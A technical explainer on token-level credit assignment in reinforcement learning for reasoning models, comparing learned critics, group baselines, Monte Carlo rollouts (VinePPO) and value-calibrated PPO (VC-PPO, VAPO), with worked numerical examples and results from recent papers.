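# Learned critics, Monte Carlo estimates and token-level credit in reinforcement learning for reasoning

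## How a reward at the end becomes a weight on each token

Reinforcement learning is now a standard late stage in training language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like the successful ones more likely. The check usually returns a single number for the whole solution, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. But a solution may run to tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time), and the optimiser needs a number for each token to set whether it becomes more or less likely at that position, and by how much.

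Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, a name that goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. There are four main ways to handle it in language-model training. A second network, the critic, can learn to predict how a half-written solution will turn out. The training algorithm can instead sample continuations of it and count how many succeed. It can also give every token of a solution the same weight, or take rewards for single tokens or steps from another model.

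The two best-known algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses a critic, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which gives the same weight to every token in a response. Early training on human preferences mostly used PPO. After GRPO produced strong reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, open-source developers largely dropped the critic. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), they cited the critic's memory use, its unreliable predictions, and the simplicity of training without it. More recently, several groups have brought critics back and reported strong results.

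### Text generation as a series of decisions

The *policy* is the language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token. A *state* is the prompt plus all tokens written so far, and an *action* is the choice of the next token. Adding the chosen token to the text gives the next state, so the only randomness comes from the policy's own sampling. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress that this differs from most reinforcement learning problems. Every action earns zero except the last, which earns the *outcome reward* R. A *rollout* is one complete sampled solution.

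The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected outcome reward if the current policy carries on from there. With rewards of 0 and 1 it is simply the chance of ending on the right answer. The *advantage* of a token is the amount by which it raises or lowers that chance:

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

The general definition of advantage compares the expected reward after an action with the expected reward before it. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) derives the short form above from the facts that appending a token to a text has only one possible result and that the reward comes only at the end. The formula also holds when an "action" is a run of tokens, so a whole reasoning step can have an advantage.

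Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and one of its correct solutions has four steps. Step 1 restates the problem, step 2 finds a substitution that makes the problem easy, step 3 rearranges the result a little clumsily, and step 4 works out the answer. The true values of the states before these steps are 0.40, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.88, and the value after step 4 is 1. The advantages of the steps are therefore 0, +0.50, −0.02 and +0.12.

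These advantages add up to 0.60, the difference between the starting value of 0.40 and the final value of 1. The advantages along a rollout always sum to the final value minus the starting value, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Most of the credit here belongs to step 2. Credit can be just as concentrated in real solutions. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimated step advantages on competition mathematics problems and found that most were at or near zero.

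### From weights to updates

Training aims to raise J, the expected outcome reward. The checker's verdict is a bare number, and no gradient flows through it. The probability of writing a given solution does depend smoothly on the model's parameters, however, and it is a product of token probabilities. The identity ∇π = π ∇ log π then turns the gradient of J into an average that one can estimate by sampling:

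∇J = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives token aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that raises it. Moving in that direction also changes how the model processes earlier positions, because the attention layers read from them. In this simplest form, every token of a correct solution gets weight 1 and every token of a wrong one gets weight 0. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be far from the true gradient, because a useless token in a solution that happened to be correct gets the same weight as the decisive one.

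Practical methods put an estimate of the advantage, Âₜ, in place of R:

ĝ = average over rollouts of Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

A positive Âₜ makes the token more likely in that state and a negative one makes it less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write pretraining, imitation of worked solutions, PPO and GRPO all in this form and call the multiplier the gradient coefficient. This coefficient is 1 on every token for imitation and is mainly the advantage estimate for the reinforcement learning methods.

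PPO also limits how far an update can go. Generating rollouts is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and meanwhile the policy drifts away from the one that wrote the solutions. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore track the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its old one, and maximise

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

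with ε around 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, its gradient vanishes once the probability passes 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes below 0.08. A token that has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient and can still come back.

The clipped objective averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, compared with −0.39 for the same objective without clipping, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. GRPO kept the clipping, which limits how much a weight can change a token's probability within one batch but does not determine the weight itself.

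### Why a baseline leaves the average alone

Most of these methods subtract something from the reward. A *baseline* b(s) is a number that may depend on the state but does not depend on the token chosen there. Its contribution to the expected gradient in state s is

Σₐ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity above, and the second uses the fact that the next-token probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. So any such baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

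*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves this for baselines that depend on everything sampled before the action. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) extends the condition to baselines that use any information independent of the next token, given the text so far. The baseline can therefore use a reference answer or the rewards of other solutions to the same problem, but not the solution's own later tokens or its own reward.

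In the four-step example, a constant baseline of 0.40 gives every step of the correct solution a weight of 1 − 0.40 = +0.60, including step 1, which achieved nothing, and step 3, which did slight harm. In effect, each step gets credit for the total gain from all four.

Averaged over many rollouts, the weight on each step approaches its true advantage. After step 1, 40% of continuations succeed and give the step a weight of +0.60, and 60% fail and give it −0.40, so the average is 0. After step 2, 90% succeed, so that step's average weight is 0.90 × 0.60 − 0.10 × 0.40 = +0.50.

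The average weight on step 3 is 0.88 × 0.60 − 0.12 × 0.40 = +0.48, while its true advantage is −0.02. The weight is too high by 0.50, which is the gap between the value of the state, 0.90, and the baseline, 0.40. The average weight on every alternative to step 3 is too high by the same amount, and the proof above shows that a constant shared by all the options in a state cancels. Only the differences between the options affect the expected gradient, so it is still correct.

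### The group baseline

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, obtains its baseline by sampling a group of G solutions to the same problem. With r̄ for the group's mean reward and σ for its standard deviation, every token of solution i gets the weight

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

A later variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by σ and uses Âᵢ = rᵢ − r̄. If four solutions in a group of ten are right, r̄ is 0.40, and the weights are +0.60 for the right ones and −0.40 for the wrong ones. Dividing by σ, which is 0.49 here, gives +1.22 and −0.82.

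Dividing by σ changes how much a problem counts relative to others but keeps the balance among its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that σ is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, which makes the advantages larger. With one right answer in sixteen, σ is 0.24, and the division raises that answer's weight from +0.94 to +3.87. In an evenly split group, the weight of a right answer rises only from +0.50 to +1.00. A group whose rewards are all the same produces no update.

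Strictly speaking, the group mean violates the condition for a harmless baseline, because it includes the solution's own reward. A related method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), averages only the other solutions' rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues show that the GRPO advantage, before division by the standard deviation, equals the leave-one-out advantage times (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. Using the group mean therefore makes the gradient slightly shorter but doesn't change its direction. In the group of ten, three of the nine other solutions are correct when the solution being weighted is correct, so its leave-one-out weight is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67, and nine tenths of that is 0.60.

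### The critic and lambda

A critic V̂ is typically a copy of the language model whose output layer produces one number instead of a distribution over tokens. Training fits it to reduce the squared gap between its prediction in each state and the reward that the rollout finally earned. There are two simple ways to turn its predictions into advantages:

Âₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Âₜ = R − V̂(sₜ)

The first follows the definition of the advantage and uses the critic for both terms, while the second uses the critic only as a baseline.

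*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, connects the two through a setting called lambda (λ), between 0 and 1. Write δₜ for the one-step change V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), with the true reward R standing in for the prediction once the solution is complete. Then

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 only the first term remains, which gives the first formula. At λ = 1 all the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the second formula, R − V̂(sₜ). For values in between, Wei and colleagues describe GAE as a weighted mix of estimates, each of which uses the actual solution for some number of tokens and then the critic's prediction in place of the rest. Researchers call this substitution *bootstrapping*, and GAE relies on it more when λ is smaller.

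Suppose a flawed critic predicts 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 for the four states of the example. Its prediction rises after the empty restatement and barely changes after the decisive substitution. The table treats each step as one action.

| Weight on | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0 | +0.50 | −0.02 | +0.12 |
| Group baseline of 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
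| Perfect critic, λ = 1 | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Flawed critic, λ = 1 | +0.60 | +0.45 | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| Flawed critic, λ = 0.5 | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Flawed critic, λ = 0 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.35 |

No row below the first matches the true advantages, not even the one for the perfect critic at λ = 1, though a perfect critic would match them exactly at λ = 0. With the flawed critic at λ = 0, the largest weight falls on step 4, the only step where the critic's prediction is compared with the real result.

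To tell which of these rows are wrong on average, we have to consider what else the model might have done in this solution. Suppose that after the restatement it finds the substitution one time in six and otherwise begins a long expansion, which leaves it a 30% chance of success. The chance of success after the restatement is the weighted average of the two options, 0.40. Suppose also that the critic predicts 0.65 after the expansion and 0.60 after the substitution.

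With λ = 1, the substitution gets an average weight of 0.90 − 0.55 = +0.35 and the expansion gets 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25. The prediction of 0.55 is bad, but it is subtracted from both, so the gap between them is still the true one, 0.60. With λ = 0, the substitution gets 0.60 − 0.55 = +0.05 and the expansion gets 0.65 − 0.55 = +0.10. Training now favours the expansion, the worse step, and more rollouts would make it do so more reliably. The error comes from V̂(sₜ₊₁), the prediction after the token, which depends on the token chosen, so the proof about baselines doesn't cover it.

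Setting λ = 1 is safe in the sense that the expected gradient is correct however poor the critic is, while a lower λ introduces bias when the critic is inaccurate. On simulated walking robots, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99, so some bias was worth accepting. Wen and colleagues report that λ is usually about 0.95 for training on human preferences and very close to 1 for training on checkable answers. A setting that works on one task may not work on another, partly because solutions differ in length. With λ = 0.95, the real reward has little effect on a token a hundred places before the end, because 0.95 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.006. Some newer methods tie λ to the length of the solution.

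### Rollouts from the middle of a solution

A robot halfway through a fall cannot go back and try again. A language model can resume from any intermediate state, because feeding it the partial text restores that state in full. VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses this to do without a critic. It samples K continuations from a state and averages their rewards, which gives a *Monte Carlo estimate* of the value:

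V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

Âₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The second line has the same form as GAE at λ = 0, but its errors behave differently. A learned critic can consistently overrate or underrate a type of step, whereas sampling errors average out to zero. The expected gradient is therefore correct for any number K of continuations per state, even one.

These estimates vary widely, though. With nine continuations from a state of true value 0.40, the standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 9), or about 0.16. An estimated advantage is the difference between two such estimates, and for step 2 its standard error is about 0.19, so a true advantage of +0.50 will usually be large enough to detect. For step 3 the standard error is about 0.15 and the true advantage is only −0.02, so nine continuations give almost no evidence of whether the step helped or hurt. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take roughly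 2,000 continuations from each of the two states.

The group baseline is also a Monte Carlo estimate, made once at the prompt and used for the whole solution. This is why Wen and colleagues classify GRPO as the λ = 1 estimator with a shared baseline.

With *process rewards*, a second model or a human labeller assigns a reward rₖ to individual tokens or steps. The weight on a token then depends on the sum of the rewards from that token onward, Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + …, usually minus a baseline.

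### Bias, variance and the quality of a critic

The leave-one-out group baseline, a critic at λ = 1 and Monte Carlo rollouts from each state all have the same expected gradient before clipping. Given enough samples, they reinforce the same steps, though they can weight any one solution differently. A flawed critic at a lower λ can change the expected gradient, as can process rewards that conflict with the final-answer reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each problem contributes to it.

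Agreement on average is worth less when the batch is small. For a gradient averaged over B rollouts, Wei and colleagues split the expected squared distance from the true gradient into two parts:

error = ‖bias‖² + variance / B

Quadrupling the number of rollouts cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the bias unchanged. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues considered bias more harmful because it can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited data. More rollouts can in principle make the variance as small as needed, but generating them takes much of the compute used to train a reasoning model.

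This is where the quality of a baseline matters. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average squared weight R − b in a state of value V is

V(1 − V) + (V − b)²

The first term comes from the randomness of the remaining steps, which no baseline removes. The second comes from the baseline's error. In the state before step 3, where V is 0.90, the total is 0.34 with the group baseline of 0.40, 0.18 with the flawed critic's 0.60, and 0.09 with a perfect critic. Before step 2, the flawed critic is slightly worse than the group mean, at 0.26 against 0.24. A mediocre critic can therefore do better than the group baseline late in a solution, when the state has moved far from where it began, and worse near the start.

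*Explained variance* sums this up in one number that a training run can compute from each batch:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V̂) / Var(R)

Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when it is above zero, the critic leaves less variance in the weights than a constant baseline would. At zero or below, the critic's errors vary at least as much as the true values it is meant to predict, so a constant baseline would do as well or better.

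The size of explained variance is harder to interpret than its sign. If training visited the four states of the example equally often, the flawed critic would have an explained variance of about 0.12. Even the perfect critic would reach only 0.26, because most of the variation in rewards comes from luck that can't be predicted from the state. As Pan and colleagues note, this luck shrinks explained variance without changing its sign. A score of 0.2 may therefore be close to the best possible on one set of problems and poor on another.

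Lower variance also does not always mean faster learning. The baseline that minimizes gradient variance also accounts for how strongly each possible token would move the parameters, so it is not exactly the true value. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) constructs a case in which learning over a limited number of updates is slower and less stable with this baseline than with the ordinary value, even though the baseline gives the same expected gradient with less noise at every fixed policy.

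## VinePPO and the test of the critic against 256 rollouts

The true value of a partial solution is never observed during training, only the reward from one continuation. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true values by sampling hundreds of continuations, then compared an ordinary PPO critic's predictions with those estimates. The critic did poorly, especially at distinguishing good next steps from bad ones. Their method, VinePPO, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, uses the same kind of sampling during training, but with fewer continuations.

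### From step boundaries to weights

VinePPO starts from an ordinary PPO batch and splits each solution into steps using a simple text rule, such as splitting at line breaks. The policy samples K = 9 new continuations from the prompt and another nine from each boundary between steps. The value estimate for each of these points is the fraction of its continuations that reach the right answer. The end of the solution needs no sampling because its reward is already known.

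VinePPO weights every token in a step by the change in the estimated value across that step, then applies the usual clipped PPO update. It uses the extra continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train on them.

VinePPO therefore assigns credit per step. If a step contains one decisive token and thirty routine ones, all of them get the same credit. Giving each token its own credit would require rollouts from every token.

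One of the paper's worked solutions finds a/b given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. The model succeeded in about 40% of its continuations from the prompt. The solution's first line only introduced the expansion of the product, and the success rate did not change. The second line contained the expansion, (2a + 7b) + (−7a + 2b)i, and every continuation from there succeeded. The remaining lines set the real part to zero and solved for a/b.

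VinePPO gives the expansion a weight of about +0.6 and every other line zero. A group baseline of 0.4 gives every line +0.6, including the announcement and the routine algebra at the end. PPO's weights depend on its critic. If the critic's prediction stays at 0.4 throughout, PPO with λ = 1 also gives every line +0.6.

This sampling takes a lot of compute. If a solution has eight steps of equal length and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, then sampling nine continuations from the prompt and nine from each of the seven boundaries between steps produces about 40 times as much text as the solution itself.

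### Comparing predictions with measured values

To test the critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues used DeepSeekMath 7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. They sampled 256 continuations from each of a set of intermediate states and treated the success rate as that state's true value.

VinePPO first counted how many value predictions fell within 0.05 of the 256-rollout estimate. The critic's share rose to about 65% during training, while the share for VinePPO's nine-rollout estimates was between 70% and 90%.

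These scores are weaker evidence about accuracy on difficult states than they seem. An estimate from nine rollouts must be a multiple of 1/9. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, so VinePPO's estimate is never within 0.05 of it. If the true value is 0.99, all nine rollouts succeed 91% of the time, giving an estimate of 1, which counts as accurate. VinePPO could score 70–90% only because the outcome was almost settled in most of the tested states. A critic could likewise reach 65% on settled states alone while being wrong about nearly every state where the next step still mattered.

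In a second test, the policy wrote five alternative next steps from the same state, and 256 rollouts from each showed which was best. For most of training, the critic picked the best step close to 20% of the time, the rate expected from random choice. VinePPO's estimates picked it more often.

The 256-rollout reference also has sampling noise. For a true value of 0.5, its standard error is √(0.25 / 256), or about 0.03, and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 0.04. Suppose the true values of the five alternatives follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best one then leads the runner-up by only about 0.03 on average, so noise will often make the reference rank the wrong alternative first. Even a perfect critic would score well below 100% on such sets. But this noise lowers every method's score, so it can't explain why the critic did worse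 than nine rollouts on the same test.

The third finding was that the critic's error grew as a solution went on, while the error of VinePPO's estimates shrank. VinePPO's error shrinks because the variance of a nine-rollout average is V(1 − V)/9, which goes to zero as success or failure becomes certain. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggested that the critic's error grows because the critic relies on memorisation. Early states resemble one another across solutions to the same problem, so a critic can memorise them, but late states are nearly all unique. A simpler possible cause is that the critic's prediction hardly moves from the problem's average success rate, so its error grows as the true value moves away from that average.

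In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two newer models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, again with 256 continuations per state. The ordinary PPO critic's mean squared error generally rose as the solution progressed, reaching about 0.15 at the last position tested. A constant prediction would do about as badly. For a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, always predicting 0.8 gives a mean squared error of about 0.16 near the end, where the true value is close to 0 or 1.

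Liang and colleagues' version of the choice test compared states at the same stage of different solutions to one problem, whereas the candidates in the VinePPO test shared a common beginning. Even so, the critic's accuracy at finding the best state was only about 15% at the last position, after correction for chance. They also correlated step-by-step changes in the critic's predictions with changes in the measured values. The correlation was close to zero for analysing the problem and carrying out a plan, the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of the sample. The critic had trained for 50 steps before the policy began to change, so poor initialisation is unlikely to fully explain these results.

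### Why the critic's explained variance was high

In the VinePPO experiments, the critic was close to chance at choosing between five next steps, but the usual training statistics did not reveal the problem. Its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which looks like the score of a good critic.

The answer is that explained variance pools all problems together, and problems differ far more in difficulty than alternative steps differ in quality. Suppose true values have a variance of 0.16 across problems and only 0.0025 among alternative steps from the same state. These correspond to standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.05. A critic that predicts the average success rate of each problem, and nothing else, then explains

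0.16 / (0.16 + 0.0025) ≈ 98%

of the variance in true value. It also gives all five alternatives the same score, so its choice among them is a coin toss.

Training code normally computes explained variance against the rewards, and the luck in those rewards lowers it. If half of all solutions are right, the rewards have a variance of 0.25, and the same critic scores 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. It can still reach the observed range if enough problems are very easy or very hard. Suppose the model always solves 40% of the problems, never solves another 40%, and solves the rest half the time. Knowing each problem's difficulty then gives an explained variance of exactly 0.80, without any information about individual steps.

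This arithmetic shows that a critic can score highly even when its ranking is useless. Two studies from 2026 found that real critics largely behave this way.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, collected about 5,000 intermediate states from roughly 1,000 mathematics problems and estimated the value of each state from 20 continuations. They froze the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained only the critic. They compared the critic with the group average, a single number for each problem.

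| Prediction | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Group average | 0.164 |
| Critic (λ = 1), problems not seen in training | 0.161 |
| Critic (λ = 1), problems seen in training | 0.152 |

Twenty continuations give only a rough estimate of the true value. When that value is 0.5, sampling error alone averages about 0.09. The real errors are therefore smaller than those in the table, but the comparison between the rows still holds. The critic was about as accurate as the group average before training on the same problems, and slightly more accurate afterwards. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the group average from the critic's predictions, the differences clustered tightly around zero.

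In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the same effect value flattening. They took 64 solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and estimated the value at 19 points within each, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. These estimates often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved and in some cases moved in the opposite direction.

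During training, the critic got better at separating right solutions from wrong ones by its average prediction, but a smaller share of the variation in its predictions came from differences within a solution. So the critic learned mostly about whole solutions rather than the steps inside them.

Li and colleagues trace part of this to the critic's loss. With λ = 1, the training target is the final reward R at every position. If vₜ is the prediction at position t and v̄ is its average over the T positions of a solution, the loss for that solution splits exactly into two terms:

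(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second term is the variance of the predictions within the solution, so the loss penalises any difference between them. In the correct four-step solution from the previous section, the true values are 0.40, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.88. Predicting these values gives a loss of 0.186. Predicting their average of 0.645 at all four positions lowers the loss to 0.126, even though identical predictions can't show which step was decisive.

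Even with this penalty, the squared error averaged over all the solutions the policy might write is lowest at the true values, because a critic that predicts them also gives low values to the states that usually lead to failure. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the flattening should disappear, so the split of the loss explains it only in combination with limited training. Li and colleagues name a second cause of this kind. Neighbouring states share nearly all their tokens and produce nearly the same gradient, so thousands of positions in one solution carry much less information than the same number of independent states would.

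A similar pattern appeared in FrozenLake, a small maze game with known true values. With the same training set-up, larger mazes led to smoother and less accurate predictions.

Measured against rewards, Liang and colleagues' critic had an explained variance of 0.45 with the smaller model and 0.56 with the larger one. Both are well above zero, so the critic was useful as a baseline by the previous section's criterion. Yet the changes in its value estimates from step to step had almost no relation to the real changes in value. Explained variance measures how much noise a critic removes across a batch, and a critic can remove noise without being able to tell which step mattered.

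### How many steps matter

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps on MATH problems change the chance of success very little, so a critic with flat predictions is often close to right about a single step. A few steps, such as the expansion in the problem about a/b, accounted for most of the changes.

Newer reasoning models write much longer solutions, with false starts and corrections. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) presents one in full, a 67,117-character solution by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, with 16 continuations sampled from each of 128 line breaks. Early on, the model set up an area calculation several times, made mistakes in it and corrected them, and the estimated value moved between 0.62 and 1.00. In a long stretch after that, every sampled continuation succeeded, so the estimated changes in value were all zero. The true changes may not have been zero, because 16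 successes out of 16 are compatible with a true value as low as about 0.83. Still, the steps that decided the outcome seem to be in roughly the first quarter of the text.

The case is also evidence against looking for the important choices where the model is least certain of its next token, a method that takes less compute than rollouts. Six of the ten places it selected were in the settled stretch, where the model was only choosing between different wordings of the same thing.

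*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined which kinds of step tend to matter by sampling 50 continuations from each step of a set of reasoning traces, most of them on mathematics problems, and having a language model sort the steps by function. In correct answers from one of the models studied, the steps that most often had a clear effect were those that did actual computation or handled uncertainty. The paper uses "value" in a slightly different sense, for the share of continuations that reach the same final answer as the original, so a step that commits the model to a wrong answer also counts as important.

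### What the critic's errors did to training

The PPO runs in the VinePPO experiments used λ = 1, where the weight on a token is R − V̂(s) and the critic is only a baseline. So the bad critic made each update noisier but did not push PPO towards the wrong steps on average, though it could have at a lower λ.

The weights within one solution can still be in the wrong order, and *TPPO* (2026) derives the condition for this. At λ = 1, the weight at an earlier point minus the weight at a later point equals the change in the critic's prediction between them, since R cancels. If the prediction rises where the true value falls, the later token gets the smaller weight when accurate values would give it the larger one. Li and colleagues found predictions and true values moving in opposite directions in some of their solutions. These reversals don't contradict the baseline proof, which concerns the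 average over all the tokens the policy could have chosen in a state.

A flat critic has a milder effect. If its prediction stays near the problem's success rate, R − V̂(s) is almost the same at every position, and PPO behaves much like GRPO. This would help explain why dropping the critic often did little harm, which puzzled many developers.

To see how much noise VinePPO removes, consider a step that leaves the value unchanged at V. With a perfect critic and λ = 1, the average squared weight on that step is V(1 − V), all of it due to luck later in the solution. VinePPO's weight is the difference between two averages of K rollouts, and its average squared size is 2V(1 − V)/K. This is 2/9 of the perfect critic's figure when K = 9 and twice the perfect critic's figure when K = 1.

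The errors also combine differently. With λ = 1, a lucky finish raises the weight of every token in the solution. In VinePPO, an overestimate at one boundary raises the weight of the step before it and lowers the weight of the step after it by the same amount.

VinePPO differs from PPO in two ways. Its value estimates are more accurate, and it replaces the solution's own reward, R, with the estimated value after each step. The second change would reduce noise even compared with PPO using a perfect critic at λ = 1, so the gain in training can't all be attributed to a bad critic. One could separate the two effects by keeping R in the weight and using the rollouts only for the baseline.

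Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B and the smaller RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. VinePPO outperformed PPO and the critic-free baselines. On MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy with 9 times fewer gradient steps for RhoMath and 2.8 times fewer for DeepSeekMath. Each step took longer because of the extra sampling, but VinePPO still needed up to 3.0 times less wall-clock time.

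VinePPO also tested K = 1, 3 and 9 rollouts on the smaller model, and accuracy rose with K. The expected gradient is the same for every K, so this is good evidence that reducing noise alone improves accuracy.

VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues take this to mean that it draws more generalisable signal from each sample. That is plausible, since a uniform weight also reinforces the incidental wording of a correct solution, which may encourage memorisation when the model sees the training set repeatedly. But the comparison counts only the solutions that the optimiser trains on. VinePPO calculates each weight from many additional continuations of the same problem, so it also has more information per sample.

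The original experiments covered two models of at most 7 billion parameters, two mathematics datasets and fairly short solutions. The later tests of the critic extend the diagnosis to longer solutions and newer models, though still of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly on mathematics. They don't test whether VinePPO keeps its speed advantage on longer solutions, where it needs much more computation. The OLMo solution has 128 line breaks, and generating nine continuations from each break would produce nearly 600 times the length of the solution, if each continuation were as long as the text it replaced. Longer steps would reduce the computation, but each weight would then cover more text.

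## VC-PPO and VAPO on long reasoning chains

VinePPO's extra sampling takes a great deal of compute on long solutions. Researchers at ByteDance Seed, an AI research group at TikTok's owner, tried to fix the critic instead. They published VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO) in March 2025 and VAPO, which builds on it, a month later. The main test for both was AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Later models score far higher, so the scores below are now useful only for comparing the training methods.

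### Why the answers got shorter

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, started with PPO as developers used it for training on human preferences. They set λ to 0.95 and initialized the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. As soon as training began, accuracy fell and answers became much shorter. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so the pressure towards short answers had to come from the weights on the tokens.

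A plot of these weights by position showed a positive bias that was larger for earlier tokens. The bias arises because a reward model is trained only to score an answer at its end. When it scores an unfinished answer, it tends to give lower scores the earlier the text breaks off. Used as a critic, it therefore predicts a rising value as the answer gets longer, even if the chance of success stays the same.

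With λ = 0.95, the weight on a token far from the end is roughly the critic's average prediction over the next few dozen tokens minus its current prediction. If the prediction climbs by 0.001 per token for no good reason, each of these tokens gets about +0.02. The final reward can't correct this, because a thousand tokens before the end its coefficient in the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. So early tokens tended to get positive weights in wrong answers as well as right ones.

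Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy came to favour early tokens and so wrote shorter answers. This explanation is incomplete, because a bonus shared by every token the policy could choose in a state cancels out of the expected gradient. Answers shrink only if the critic's prediction rises more after some tokens than after others. This could plausibly happen when the policy chooses between stating an answer and checking it first. Stating the answer makes the text look finished, which raises a reward model's score, while starting a check makes it look unfinished again. The policy would then learn to leave out the checks. In the VAPO experiments, a model trained with plain PPO ended up answering directly, without any reasoning.

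### Pretraining the critic and separating the lambdas

VC-PPO first trains the critic alone, on solutions generated by a fixed policy. The critic learns to predict each solution's final reward, with λ = 1, until its loss levels off. After this pretraining, answers no longer collapsed in length, which is good evidence that the critic's initialization had caused the collapse.

The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens are advantageous, but they didn't test this. A critic can also lower its loss by learning which problems are hard, which is mostly what the critics in the previous section had learned. The critic that Li and colleagues found to be flat had also trained alone for the first 20 batches. More pretraining didn't always help. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with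 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

The other repair concerns λ, which PPO uses to compute both the weights on the policy's tokens and the critic's training target, Âₜ + V̂(sₜ). With λ = 1, this target is the reward R at every position. With λ = 0.95, the target for an early state consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions for slightly later states. Information about the reward then spreads back through the solution over many rounds of training, and the critic's early errors persist in the meantime.

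VC-PPO therefore uses λ = 1 for the critic and a lower value, such as 0.95, for the policy, where noise does more harm. Yuan and colleagues call this *decoupled GAE*. They argue that it adds no bias to the policy's gradient whatever the critic predicts, but they show only that the baseline term V̂(sₜ) drops out. When λ is below 1, errors in the critic's predictions for later states can still bias the gradient, as the first section showed.

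The experiments used the open model Qwen2.5-32B. With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With twice that limit, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. GRPO and VC-PPO scored nearly the same on science questions and programming problems, probably because most of the training data was mathematical.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

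| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so relying on its later predictions raised the score by about 12 points here. Even at λ = 0.99, the reward's coefficient in the advantage estimate is only about 0.00004 a thousand tokens before the end. Either the critic's predictions contained useful information about progress within a solution, or the reduction in noise helped more than the loss of signal hurt. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

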